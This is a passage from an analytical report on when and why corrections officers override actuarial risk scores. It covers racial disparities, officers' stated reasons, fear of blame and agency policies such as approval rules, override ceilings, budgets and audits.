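A raw gap in override rates between two groups proves little, because the groups may differ in their scores, offences or other personal characteristics. A convincing comparison would hold each of these constant in turn.

Holding the score constant is the easiest adjustment, and the Canadian prison figures show how much it can change the results. Comparing people at the same level isn't quite enough, because one group's scores may be nearer the top of that level, but a researcher with access to the records can match on exact points. The score itself can also put some people at a disadvantage. For example, a 35-year-old man with no earlier convictions and a stable life who begins a three-year sentence for a serious offence gets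 41 points on the part of the Custody Rating Scale that measures security risk. This is well inside the minimum range, which ends at 63. If he were 25, he would get 30 more points for his age at first admission, and the scale would recommend medium security.

Age strongly predicts misconduct in prison, so those points aren't arbitrary, but they do fall unevenly. The scale's other age item adds points for anyone under 30 at sentencing, and 53 percent of Black men and 47 percent of Indigenous men scored above zero on it, compared with 29 percent of white men. Staff who override scores downward more often for young Black men than for white men of the same age and score could be correcting an error if the scale gives youth too much weight. If the weight is right, equal treatment of equal scores is the better standard.

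Comparisons between groups also need to match people by offence. In Quebec, low scorers with a violent or sexual conviction were nearly five times as likely to have an override as other low scorers. Among men entering Canada's federal prisons, 31 percent of Indigenous men had an assault or a homicide-related crime as their main offence, compared with 18 percent of white men, who were more often there for drugs. This difference may explain some of the gap in overrides, but it doesn't necessarily justify it. The Custody Rating Scale already gives up to 69 points for the severity of the offence, so staff who raise the security level because of it may be counting it twice.

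People with the same score and offence can still differ in ways that an officer sees and a researcher doesn't, so their later behaviour matters. Suppose officers consider 100 Indigenous people and 100 white people, all with the same score and offence, and raise the risk level of 30 Indigenous people and 20 white people.

| | Indigenous | White |
|---|---|---|
| People raised | 30 | 20 |
| Later offend, if officers used one standard | 12 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
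| Later offend, if officers used a lower bar for Indigenous people | 6 (20%) | 8 (40%) |

In the middle row, officers raised the risk level of more Indigenous people because they correctly judged that more of them were likely to offend. In the bottom row, the low rate of offending among the Indigenous people whose risk level was raised shows that officers did so on weaker grounds.

The test can suggest bias where there is none and miss bias that exists. Officers who raise everyone above a 30 percent risk are using one standard, but if one group contains a few people at 80 percent, its average will be higher than the other's. The record of later behaviour can also be biased, because prison charges depend on which prisoners staff watch and report, and arrests depend on where police patrol. If guards write up Indigenous prisoners for things they overlook in others, unjustified overrides will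 look accurate. Serious outcomes that are hard to overlook, such as assaults with injuries, are less prone to this bias but rarer. If the higher level itself changes how people behave, it may change one group's behaviour more than the other's.

An experiment avoids these problems by keeping the case identical. Nebraska's scoring experiment, which changed only the man's name and race, could also test overrides if researchers asked each officer whether to change the resulting level. The extra question would take a minute per officer. It would work best with a case similar to those officers do override, such as a man with a low score, a violent conviction and a controlling manner.

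## The reasons officers give

An experiment like that would show which facts sway officers, but not how they explain their overrides. To learn that, researchers have read the justifications officers file and have surveyed and interviewed staff.

### What federal officers wrote

Federal officers must justify every discretionary override in writing. Cohen and colleagues sorted the reasons for 11,502 of the 13,228 discretionary overrides in their data. An officer could give several reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

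| Reason | Share of overrides | Where the federal system already covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse | 25.1% | PCRA score |
| Mental health | 14.2% | policy category, if severe |
| Noncompliance | 12.4% | PCRA score |
| Violent history or tendency | 12.4% | policy category, if persistent |
| History of sexual offending | 9.8% | policy category |
| Criminal history | 9.6% | PCRA score |
| New to supervision | 9.5% | neither |
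| Location monitoring | 8.9% | neither |

Cohen and colleagues count more than half of the reasons as repeating something the PCRA already scores, including less common ones such as employment problems and bad company. Another 36 percent are policy reasons. That figure matches the sum of the three policy rows in the table, so they probably counted an override twice if the officer cited both violence and mental health. The share of overrides with at least one policy reason could be from 14 to 36 percent.

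Cohen and colleagues describe both groups of reasons as double counting. That is more accurate for substance abuse and criminal history than for mental health, which isn't among the five areas the PCRA scores. An officer who cites mental illness is adding information that the score leaves out, though mental illness is usually a weak predictor of reoffending.

Officers who cited drugs as a reason for an override wrote about extensive use of several drugs and about people who had failed to seek adequate treatment. Cohen and colleagues infer that these officers thought the PCRA gave such problems too little weight. Neither federal study breaks down arrests by the reason for the override, so it isn't clear whether the officers were right.

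Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten removed overrides made for policy reasons from the discretionary group, then counted the reasons given for the rest. Substance abuse was a reason in 35 percent of the remaining overrides, location monitoring in 13 percent and financial penalties in 10 percent. Physical health, which would include a broken leg, was a reason in 7 percent at most.

Electronic monitoring and collecting fines take up an officer's time, and both federal studies treat these reasons as signs of workload rather than risk. That is probably right for fines but less clear for monitoring, because a court may have ordered it for someone it already thought dangerous. An officer who writes that a person is new to supervision is being cautious while getting to know them. That reason does not fit well with the usual defence of overrides, that officers know things the tool doesn't.

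### Writing for a supervisor

A federal officer writes a justification to persuade a supervisor, who has to approve the override. For *A Study on the Impact of Actuarial Assessment Tools on Probation Practices*, Silva-Roy (2020) interviewed seven former probation officers in Ontario, where overrides also need a manager's approval. One, who had since moved to federal parole work, said that decisions were usually approved if the officer could justify them. Another said that officers probably had to convince themselves first.

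Officers therefore have good reason to write down whichever reason sounds most related to risk. A drug problem is easy to cite because it is on file and nobody disputes that it matters. Unease after an interview and worry about one's own position are harder to put on a form. An officer might also decide first and look for a reason afterwards, without meaning to mislead.

Some officers gave frank reasons in the files, citing location monitoring or unpaid fines when they could have claimed that the person was dangerous. Cohen and colleagues also noticed that officers wrote long accounts of a person's mental health when they could have ticked a policy box, and suggest that officers felt the box took away their autonomy. Some of these officers may also have thought the illness wasn't severe enough for the policy, or chosen the wrong box.

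A larger gap is that officers give justifications only for overrides. Even if a quarter of these mention drugs, they can't show that drug problems lead to overrides, because officers may have left thousands of people with the same problems at their original level. People with an override of any kind had a lower average PCRA score for drugs and alcohol (0.28) than people without one (0.46). The 0.28 average includes everyone overridden under the sexual-offence policy, so drug problems may still have prompted many of the discretionary overrides. The federal studies also don't count override requests that supervisors refused.

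### How staff describe their use of the tools

Surveys can reach staff who never file an override, and can offer them more privacy than a case file. In *Practitioner Compliance With Risk/Needs Assessment Tools*, Miller and Maloney (2013) analyzed responses to a national survey from frontline community corrections staff in the United States whose agencies required them to complete a tool and base decisions on it. They grouped these staff by the pattern of their answers. About half were "substantive" compliers, who filled in the tool carefully and honestly and tended to follow it. The others filled it in but often made decisions that didn't match the result.

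Staff who believed in the tools were more likely to use them as intended. So were staff whose agencies trained and monitored them, treated them fairly and seemed confident in the tools. These are associations from one survey, and officers who already like a tool may also think better of the agency that chose it. Still, they suggest that some departures from the score reflect distrust of risk assessment itself more than anything about the person being assessed.

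For *Probation and Parole Officers' Compliance With Case Management Tools* (2018), Schaefer and Williamson emailed 125 probation and parole staff in Australia to ask more directly about departures from the tool's recommendations, and 75 replied. According to Colorado Probation's research brief of the same name, more than half said they had made decisions more or less restrictive than the tool recommended. About 44 percent sometimes disregarded needs the tool had identified, and 78 percent frequently worked on needs it hadn't.

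These are shares of staff, so they can't be compared with override rates, which are shares of cases. An officer who departs from the tool once a year and one who does it every week both count as departing. The question also combines stricter and more lenient decisions, so it can't help explain why most overrides raise the risk level. With 75 replies, a figure of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 11 points. Staff who ignore the tools may also have been less willing to answer a survey about compliance.

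In the Australian survey, emotionally exhausted staff were about 2.5 times as likely to misuse the tools. Long-serving staff and those who had come to view the people they supervised in an impersonal way also complied less. These associations don't suggest that staff were using expertise to spot rare exceptions. Staff who favoured surveillance or rehabilitation departed from the tools less than others did, while those who tried to reduce people's opportunities to offend departed from them more. The result for staff who favoured surveillance suggests that overrides don't come mainly from officers who want more control.

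Jill Viglione and her colleagues similarly found that officers in two adult probation settings in the United States nearly always completed the assessment but rarely linked the score to important decisions about supervision. *Individualizing risk*, an ethnography of parole staff in California, found that field staff placed little value on statistical tools and relied on experience, feeling and moral judgement of each parolee.

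Agencies can apparently get officers to rely less on their own impressions. *Juvenile Probation Officer Decision-Making in a Reforming State* tested juvenile probation officers in Pennsylvania with invented cases, several years into a sustained effort to introduce a risk tool. Their decisions largely followed the young person's risk and needs. Officers may do this less consistently with real cases, but the result suggests that they won't always prefer their own impressions.

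### What officers think the score leaves out

Most of the former officers in Ontario had a specific objection to the score. One said the LSI-OR "accurately measures generalized risk. But not specific risk", and gave the example of men who are violent to their partners. Such a man may have a job, friends and a sports team, which all keep his score low but don't protect the woman he lives with.

This is probably the best argument officers have for upward overrides. In Ontario's case records, scores predict violent reoffending fairly well, but those results cover all kinds of violence, so they can't establish whether the tool correctly ranks people who are violent toward their partners.

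Three of the others made the same complaint about people convicted of sexual offences. The records give less support to this complaint, because officers' changes made the tool's predictions of sexual reoffending less accurate. An officer may think a low score is wrong because the offence was terrible, even when few people with that score reoffend.

Officers also object to items that fit a person badly. One former officer described a man who scored as high risk mainly because of things he had done long ago. It was his first offence in 15 years, and the officer thought he no longer needed to be seen as often as a high-risk person. In such cases, the officer would write a long justification and lower the person to medium or low risk. The argument is sound, because a tool that counts old convictions at full weight can overstate the risk of someone who has since changed. However, staff in Ontario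 and the federal system hardly ever made this kind of override.

The answers may also be untrue. Several of the seven officers pointed out that they relied on what people told them, and on relatives and employers those people had suggested as contacts. An officer who has caught someone lying has good reason to distrust the total score, but the remedy is to correct the false item, which leaves the rest of the score intact.

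More recent work describes the signs officers look for once they know someone. For *Community supervision officers' perceptions of risk and desistance among clients on probation* (2025), Muentner, Inkpen and colleagues held nine online focus groups with 48 officers in Georgia. The officers weren't discussing overrides specifically. The warning signs they named included unemployment, drug use and antisocial friends, all of which standard tools already score. They also watched for evasiveness and for information from outside sources, and took open, frequent communication as a good sign.

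Some of these could well improve a prediction if officers recorded them consistently, as Canadian officers did with the STABLE-2007. But the Georgia officers saw noncompliance as a sign of risk, appropriate compliance as a good sign, and "overcompliance" as a sign of risk again. One officer could see someone who turns up on time and agrees with everything as reformed, while another could think the same person is hiding something. Unless officers agree on what counts as overcompliance, they will tend to treat a person's behavior as confirming whatever they already suspected.

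### Fear of blame

Many people who study overrides suspect that officers use them to avoid blame, a motive officers would be unlikely to put in a justification. If a person at a low supervision level commits a serious offence, someone will ask why the officer saw him only four times a year, but hardly anyone will question a year of close supervision for a harmless person. An officer who wants to stay out of trouble should therefore raise levels more readily than lower them.

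Silva-Roy's interviews provide some direct evidence for this. One former officer recalled that a serious failure led to a review of the file, in addition to yearly audits of a sample of cases. Another, who had about 120 cases, wondered what anyone with that many could do to "cover your ass". A third described the danger of doing less than policy required: "if I use my judgement, and this one goes bad". That officer erred on the side of caution and followed every step.

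All of that concerns following procedure or refusing to relax it. None of the quoted officers described raising someone's level to protect themselves. The interviews support blame as an explanation for the shortage of downward overrides, because an officer is most exposed to blame after lowering the level of someone who then commits a grave offence. Upward overrides are harder to explain this way, because an officer who leaves a low score alone can point to the score, and a manager can tell the public that the officer followed policy.

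Officers would also have to fear blame a great deal for it to justify the extra work of an upward override. In the smaller federal study, police arrested 0.6 percent of low-risk people for violence within a year, and moving someone from low to high risk added about 24 contacts over that time. Even if an override removed all blame, a purely self-interested officer would move an ordinary low-risk person to high risk only if one such arrest seemed worse than 4,000 extra contacts (24 divided by 0.006). Officers left seven out of eight low-risk people at that level.

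A frightened officer would do better to single out people whose next offence would look foreseeable in hindsight, such as a man with a sexual conviction. Officers in Quebec did roughly that. Viglione reported in 2019 that few probation officers were willing to supervise people convicted of sexual offences at low intensity, and that they treated the whole group as high risk regardless of score.

An officer who cares only about victims would choose the same people for overrides as an officer acting out of fear. Cohen and colleagues report that officers talk about protecting the community, but the case records cannot show whether that is their real motive or a more respectable way to describe fear. Frechette and Lussier called for research that asks officers directly why they override a score.

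Officers might also override scores upward because they notice some of the tool's errors more easily than others. An officer usually finds out when a low-risk person is arrested, and remembers it. If a high-risk person stays out of trouble, the officer can credit the supervision, because an ordinary case never shows whether the person would have done just as well with fewer meetings. After ten years of such cases, a conscientious officer who doesn't fear blame could sincerely believe that the tool underestimates risk.

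Taylor (2023), in *Sensing probation in Canada*, draws on six years as a probation practitioner to explain why staff tend to score people upward, and the software may be part of the reason. In the LSI-R program Taylor used, a single click marked a risk factor as present and turned the item green, while marking it absent took a second click and turned it red. This is one person's experience, and it concerns how items are scored, not overrides. If the design did inflate scores, officers would have had less need to raise the risk level afterwards.

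Fear of blame works least well as an explanation where officers lowered levels more often than they raised them, as happened in Guay and Parent's Quebec sample and probably near the cut-offs in Georgia. Officers there presumably disliked being blamed as much as anyone. Heavy caseloads may have pushed them to lower levels, or their agencies may have been more forgiving. Either would mean that fear of blame depends on how an agency treats its staff.

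An agency could test how much fear of discipline contributes to upward overrides. In a randomly chosen half of its offices, it could promise in writing not to discipline officers if someone they supervised at the scored level commits a grave offence. Upward overrides in those offices should then fall, because officers who were protecting themselves would have less reason to make them, while those who were thinking of the victim would continue as before.

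## Policies that limit overrides

Agencies limit overrides directly more often than they change officers' incentives, for example by promising not to discipline them. The direct limits include restricting the grounds that staff can cite, requiring a supervisor's approval and setting an override rate that staff shouldn't exceed.

### Grounds and approval

The Virginia Department of Corrections' *Community Case Opening, Supervision, and Transfer* (2022), last amended in April 2025, sets the rules for staff who use COMPAS-R, a version of COMPAS. The table compares this policy with three policies from earlier sections.

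| | Grounds | Approval to raise a level | Approval to lower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal probation | four policy categories, or any other reason the officer justifies in writing | supervisor | supervisor |
| San Luis Obispo County | a list of seven, which officers can go beyond | supervisor | supervisor |
| Oregon | a closed list | supervisor, if the county requires it | supervisor, if the county requires it |
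| Virginia | any reason the officer can document | supervisor | chief officer, after a case conference |

If a policy's list of override reasons is open-ended, officers can cite any reason, and the only real check is whether a supervisor finds it convincing. Federal supervisors approved many requests based on factors the PCRA already scores. An agency could tell supervisors to refuse such requests unless the officer explains what the score leaves out.

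Oregon limits the grounds on which an officer can override a person's initial supervision level, which a computer sets from the person's record using the Public Safety Checklist. Under the Oregon Department of Corrections rule, the officer must cite a risk factor from a second tool, a formal designation as a dangerous sexual offender, a written agency policy, or the person's unavailability for supervision. One of the permitted tools is the Ontario Domestic Assault Risk Assessment, which estimates whether a man who has assaulted his partner will do so again. An Oregon officer who thinks a general score misses that danger, as several former officers in Ontario did, can use this tool to assess it. But a single factor from the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI) is enough to justify an override, even if the person's total score is low, and a county can add grounds by writing a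 policy.

Virginia also makes officers collect more facts before they raise someone from the lowest supervision level. Officers can begin with a short version of COMPAS-R, and if it recommends low supervision, the assessment ends there unless the officer wants a higher level. In that case, the officer must first complete the full version, and its result may make an override unnecessary.

A Virginia officer who wants to lower someone's level must hold a case conference with the chief officer, who reviews the pre-sentence report, the criminal record and the person's past conduct in custody or on supervision. The procedure excludes people convicted of sexual offences. Raising a level requires only supporting documents and a supervisor's agreement. Some extra care is reasonable, because someone whose level staff wrongly lower may hurt another person. But federal officers hardly ever lowered levels,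 and the people whose levels they did lower seldom reoffended. A harder procedure for downward overrides discourages the kind of override with the better record, although that record covers very few people.

Since 2017, New York regulations have required the parole board to explain any departure from a person's COMPAS scores when it denies release. The board must name the scale it departed from and give a reason specific to that person. It doesn't have to give the same explanation when it releases someone with a high score. The rule covers release decisions, but an agency could apply the same requirement to upward overrides of supervision levels.

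### Making overrides expire

Some policies also limit how long an override lasts. When a 90-day override runs out at the San Luis Obispo County Probation Department, the officer must return the person to the scored level, reassess them or ask for a permanent override.

Once its administrative caseload unit has at least four officers, the county applies a stricter test to people on that caseload. An officer who thinks one of them needs closer supervision keeps the case for up to 90 days and tries to deal with the problem. To transfer the person, the officer must score them again and needs documents showing what they have done, such as failing counselling or no longer reporting, rather than a prediction of how they will behave. If the new score is still low, the officer takes the case to a supervisor.

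In Oregon, an override stays in force until circumstances change or someone decides that removing it is safe. Busy staff may never make that decision, as Wisconsin's many late reviews suggest. A fixed end date reduces that risk because an officer has to act to keep the higher level.

### Where the recommended ceilings come from

Sources give three figures for how often staff should override a score. The LS/CMI manual limits overrides to fewer than 10 percent of cases, according to MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments*. Other accounts attribute a figure of about 5 percent to the tool's developers. The lowest figure, 2 to 3 percent, apparently comes from a 2014 National Center for State Courts primer for courts that Cohen and colleagues cite.

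None of these ceilings seems to be based on research. Cohen and colleagues describe them as suggestions from the tools' developers and call for someone to work out the best rate.

Few agencies would meet the stricter ceilings. Quebec's larger sample, at 4.1 percent, and the New Mexico jail, at 4.8 percent, meet the 5 percent ceiling. Ohio's youth service meets only the 10 percent ceiling. Ontario, at 15.4 percent, and Wisconsin, where agents changed at least 29 percent of levels, exceed all three. Only the early Ontario sample falls within the 2 to 3 percent range, and it had only 19 overrides, too few to support that ceiling.

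Overrides can make predictions less accurate even when an agency stays within its limit. In the smaller federal study, officers overrode 9.4 percent of risk levels, just under the 10 percent limit, and the adjusted levels predicted arrests less well than the original ones.

A high override rate can also be justified. If a tool puts too many people in too high a risk level, as the LS/CMI did in Minnesota, officers could override more than 10 percent of scores and be right in most cases. It would be better to move the cut points. A ceiling is therefore more useful as a trigger for review, as in Minnesota's draft policy, than as a limit on individual officers.

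### The federal change for people convicted of sexual offences

The largest known change to an override policy concerns sexual offences in the federal system. In the smaller federal study, Cohen and colleagues found that officers overrode the risk level of 77 percent of people whose main conviction was for a sexual offence, compared with 5 percent of those convicted of drug offences.

Officers must now finish a thorough background investigation before assigning a supervision level to people convicted of sexual offences. Cohen and colleagues attribute the change to research on how this group scores and reoffends. Under the old policy, people in this group stayed at the top level unless an officer acted after the first assessment. The new policy removes that default, but officers can still choose the top level after the investigation.

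The change could also narrow a racial gap in overrides. In the smaller study, officers made policy overrides for 8.0 percent of white people and 3.6 percent of Black people, while the rates of discretionary overrides were almost equal, at 3.1 and 2.8 percent.

No published figures seem to show what has happened to overrides since. Any comparison of the years before and after will also have to account for the violence measure the federal system added in mid-2017, which changed some people's levels without an override.

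The older records can at least be used to estimate how much limits on overrides would have affected accuracy. The table shows the AUC for arrests within a year, recalculated under several limits for the 58,524 people in the smaller study. The calculations assume that a different supervision level would not have changed who was arrested.

| Limit | People with an override | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None: overrides as officers made them | 9.4% | 0.673 |
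| Half the overrides, chosen at random | 4.7% | 0.684 |
| No move of more than one level | 9.4% | 0.688 |
| No overrides under the sexual-offence policy | 4.8% | 0.691 |
| No sexual-offence overrides, and no move of more than one level | 4.8% | 0.694 |
| No overrides at all | 0% | 0.697 |

The overrides caused a total loss of 0.024, about three-quarters of it from those made under the sexual-offence policy. The new policy could recover that three-quarters if officers left everyone in this group at their scored level after investigating, but it would recover much less if most investigations still ended with the person placed at the top level.

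A one-level limit would recover about two-thirds of the loss, even though it wouldn't stop any overrides, because the most damaging ones moved people straight from low to high. A 5 percent ceiling would recover only about half if supervisors couldn't tell good requests from bad ones, since it would then roughly amount to halving the number of overrides at random. The LS/CMI user guide applies the one-level limit only to downward overrides.

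### The case for and against a ban

The last row of the table supports banning overrides altogether. A ban would also save officers time. If people with overrides had received the usual number of contacts for their original level, federal officers would have made about 6,700 fewer contacts a month with them or people who knew them. The overrides raised the total number of contacts by about 7 percent.

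The main objection to limiting overrides, which Cohen and colleagues raise, is that staff would use their discretion in hidden ways, by altering answers on the assessment or supervising people more closely than their risk level calls for. The agency would then lose the accuracy it hoped to gain.

The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since no study seems to have tracked an agency before and after it banned overrides. In Nebraska's experiment, officers given identical facts often disagreed about the score. An officer could therefore easily add a few points unnoticed, but the experiment doesn't show that anyone does so on purpose. Surveys of staff in Australia and the United States found that many complete the tool and then make decisions that don't match it, so staff in some agencies already use discretion in hidden ways as well as through open overrides.

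Federal records suggest otherwise. In the smaller study, Cohen and colleagues found that the number of contacts matched the assigned level, whether officers had raised or lowered it. Officers averaged 1.0 contacts a month for the 57 people they had lowered from low/moderate to low, about the same as for others at the low level. But these officers had the power to change the level. They might follow it less closely if they disagreed with it and couldn't change it.

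An agency that banned overrides could check whether officers were altering scores instead. For example, 10 is the highest score in the low level of the LS/CMI. If 45 people in every 1,000 scored 10 and another 45 scored 11 before the ban, but 30 scored 10 and 60 scored 11 afterwards, officers would probably have added a point to the scores of about 15 people who should have scored 10. Counts for each item would show which items officers used to add the point. A tool like Oregon's Public Safety Checklist would prevent this kind of change because a computer fills it in from official records, but it couldn't make an officer supervise at the resulting level.

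A full ban would also prevent overrides in real exceptions, such as when someone has entered a hospice or is threatening a particular person. A narrower ban could still allow these. In the larger federal study, 46 percent of all overrides raised someone from the low level, and on average those people's risk was far too low to justify moving them up even one level. An agency could forbid upward overrides from the low level except where there is a specific threat, and leave the rest of its policy unchanged.

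### Overrides as a limited budget

Another option is to give each officer a fixed number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) works out how a sensible person would use such an allowance.

In their model, a caseworker has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, two households arrive and there is one place. The standard rule gives the place to the needier household, but the caseworker can use an override to give it to the other household, which sometimes would benefit more. The caseworker knows exactly how much good an override would do in the current period, but not what later periods will bring.

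The best policy is to use an override only when the gain is at least as large as the value of saving it. Let V(t, k) be the total benefit the caseworker can expect with t periods and k overrides left. The gain then has to reach

V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1),

which is how much worse off the caseworker would be in the remaining periods with one override fewer.

With one override and two periods left, this threshold is the average gain in the last period. Suppose half of all periods offer no gain, 45 percent offer a gain of 1 and 5 percent offer a gain of 20. The average is 1.45, so a caseworker who sees a gain of 1 in the first period should save the override for the chance of a 20. If instead half of periods offer no gain and half offer a gain of 1, the average is 0.5, and the caseworker should use the override on a gain of 1 in the first period.

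If every gain were ten times larger, the caseworker would still make both decisions the same way, because the threshold would also be ten times higher. Pokharel and colleagues prove this for any number of periods and overrides and for a broad family of distributions of gains. How often the caseworker uses an override depends on the shape of the distribution. In their examples, rare but very large gains make it worth waiting.

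Pokharel and colleagues then looked at records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there assigned households to emergency shelter or to transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no scoring tool and no cap on overrides. The researchers used a decision tree to infer the caseworkers' usual rule from 34 facts about each household, and counted a placement that broke this rule as an override.

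Caseworkers took available space into account. When the inferred rule pointed to transitional housing, the odds that they would send someone to a shelter instead fell by about 5 percent for each household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. The odds of an override of either kind were 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and higher in October, when the federal budget year begins, than in most other months. Both patterns fit a budget that people spend early, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that weekend staffing and a different mix of cases on Mondays could also explain the Monday increase.

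The model applies to corrections better than the data do. If real exceptions to risk scores are like Meehl's broken leg, rare but with a very large gain from an override, officers with a limited number of overrides should save them for those cases. But the model assumes that the decision-maker can see how much good an override would do. Federal officers mostly chose people for whom an override made the forecast worse. A limit would reduce the number of overrides without helping officers choose better cases.

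In the model's last period, a leftover override has no further value, so the threshold falls to zero and any gain justifies using it. Officers whose allowance expired every December would have a reason to use it up on weak cases before then. Others would have no overrides left when a credible threat arose. An agency that wanted an allowance could let officers carry unused overrides forward and exempt urgent cases from the limit.

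### Whether any control works

No published study seems to have measured override rates or accuracy before and after an agency introduced one of these controls. Comparisons between agencies aren't encouraging. Officers in Ontario and the federal system both needed a superior's approval for an override, and in both places the adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Superiors may still have refused overrides that would have been even less accurate, but neither set of records includes refused requests. San Luis Obispo could count its refusals because supervisors send them by email.

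Training may not be enough to limit overrides. MHS recommends it to stop officers counting the same problem twice, but also describes a study by Jill Viglione, based on 1,085 hours of observation and interviews, in which trained probation officers often departed from their training. Most commonly, they overrode a result upward. The study didn't compare them with untrained officers, who might have done so more often.

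*Advancing Fairness and Transparency* (Desmarais, D'Amora and Tavárez, 2022), a set of national guidelines for the United States, draws on research and on an advisory group of nearly 30 researchers, practitioners and policymakers. It recommends that agencies have a written policy and require staff to justify departures from the tool's results. Supervisors should review cases at least twice a year to see whether decisions match those results, and every six months the agency should compare decisions and supervision levels by race, ethnicity and gender.

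The guideline on departures sets no maximum rate. It accepts caseload size and a shortage of programme places as possible reasons for a departure, though neither has anything to do with a person's risk. Using these reasons is defensible in a decision about services, but an agency that records that decision as a change of risk level will mislead the next person who reads the file.

Desmarais and colleagues regard agreement between assessors as good from 0.60 upward, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and agencies could apply the same standard to overrides. In the Canadian field study of the Static-99, agreement on whether to override was 0.15. An agency could have a second officer judge a sample of cases without seeing the first officer's decision, and tighten its grounds for overrides if agreement was that low.

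### An audit of 1,000 cases

An agency can check its own overrides with records it already holds. In an invented example, an agency scored 1,000 people two years ago, 500 of them as low risk, 300 as moderate and 200 as high. Officers raised 95 people by one level and lowered 15, so the override rate was 11 percent, just over the 10 percent ceiling. Of those overrides, 86 percent went up, compared with the 65 percent expected if officers had picked people and directions at random, so the officers leaned towards raising levels. Neither figure shows whether the overrides were correct.

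The auditor next compares two racial groups. One reason for this comparison is that, according to MHS, workers in the Quebec youth sample were more likely to raise the risk level of Black young people than of white young people.

| Original level | Group A | Raised | Group B | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 40 (10%) | 100 | 15 (15%) |
| Moderate | 100 | 10 (10%) | 200 | 30 (15%) |
| High | 25 | – | 175 | – |
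| All | 525 | 50 (9.5%) | 475 | 45 (9.5%) |

The overall override rates are identical, but many more people in group B started at high risk, where officers couldn't raise them. Among people who could be raised, officers raised those in group B 50% more often than those in group A, a difference the overall rates don't show. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. The auditor should then compare people with the same exact score and type of offence, and read the reasons officers gave in the files.

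When officers did not change the risk level, about 10 percent of people rated low reoffended, compared with about 30 percent of those rated moderate and 50 percent of those rated high.

| Move | People | Reoffended | Midpoint between the two levels | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 55 | 5 (9%) | 20% | original level |
| Moderate to high | 40 | 17 (43%) | 40% | adjusted level |
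| Moderate to low | 10 | 1 (10%) | 20% | adjusted level |
| High to moderate | 5 | 1 (20%) | 40% | adjusted level |

The last column shows the results of the squared-error test. People whom officers raised from low were no more likely to reoffend than others scored low. These overrides could be justified only if closer supervision prevented more than half of the offences these people would otherwise have committed. The overrides from moderate to high look sound, but 40 people are too few to be sure. Even if those 40 were no riskier than others scored moderate, there would be about a one in sixteen chance of 17 or more reoffending.

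Across the whole agency, overrides lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.724 for the original levels to 0.720 for the adjusted ones. If officers had stopped raising people from low but kept all their other overrides, the AUC would have been 0.729, higher than for the original levels. The agency should therefore restrict upward overrides from low now, and pool several years of records before deciding on the rest.
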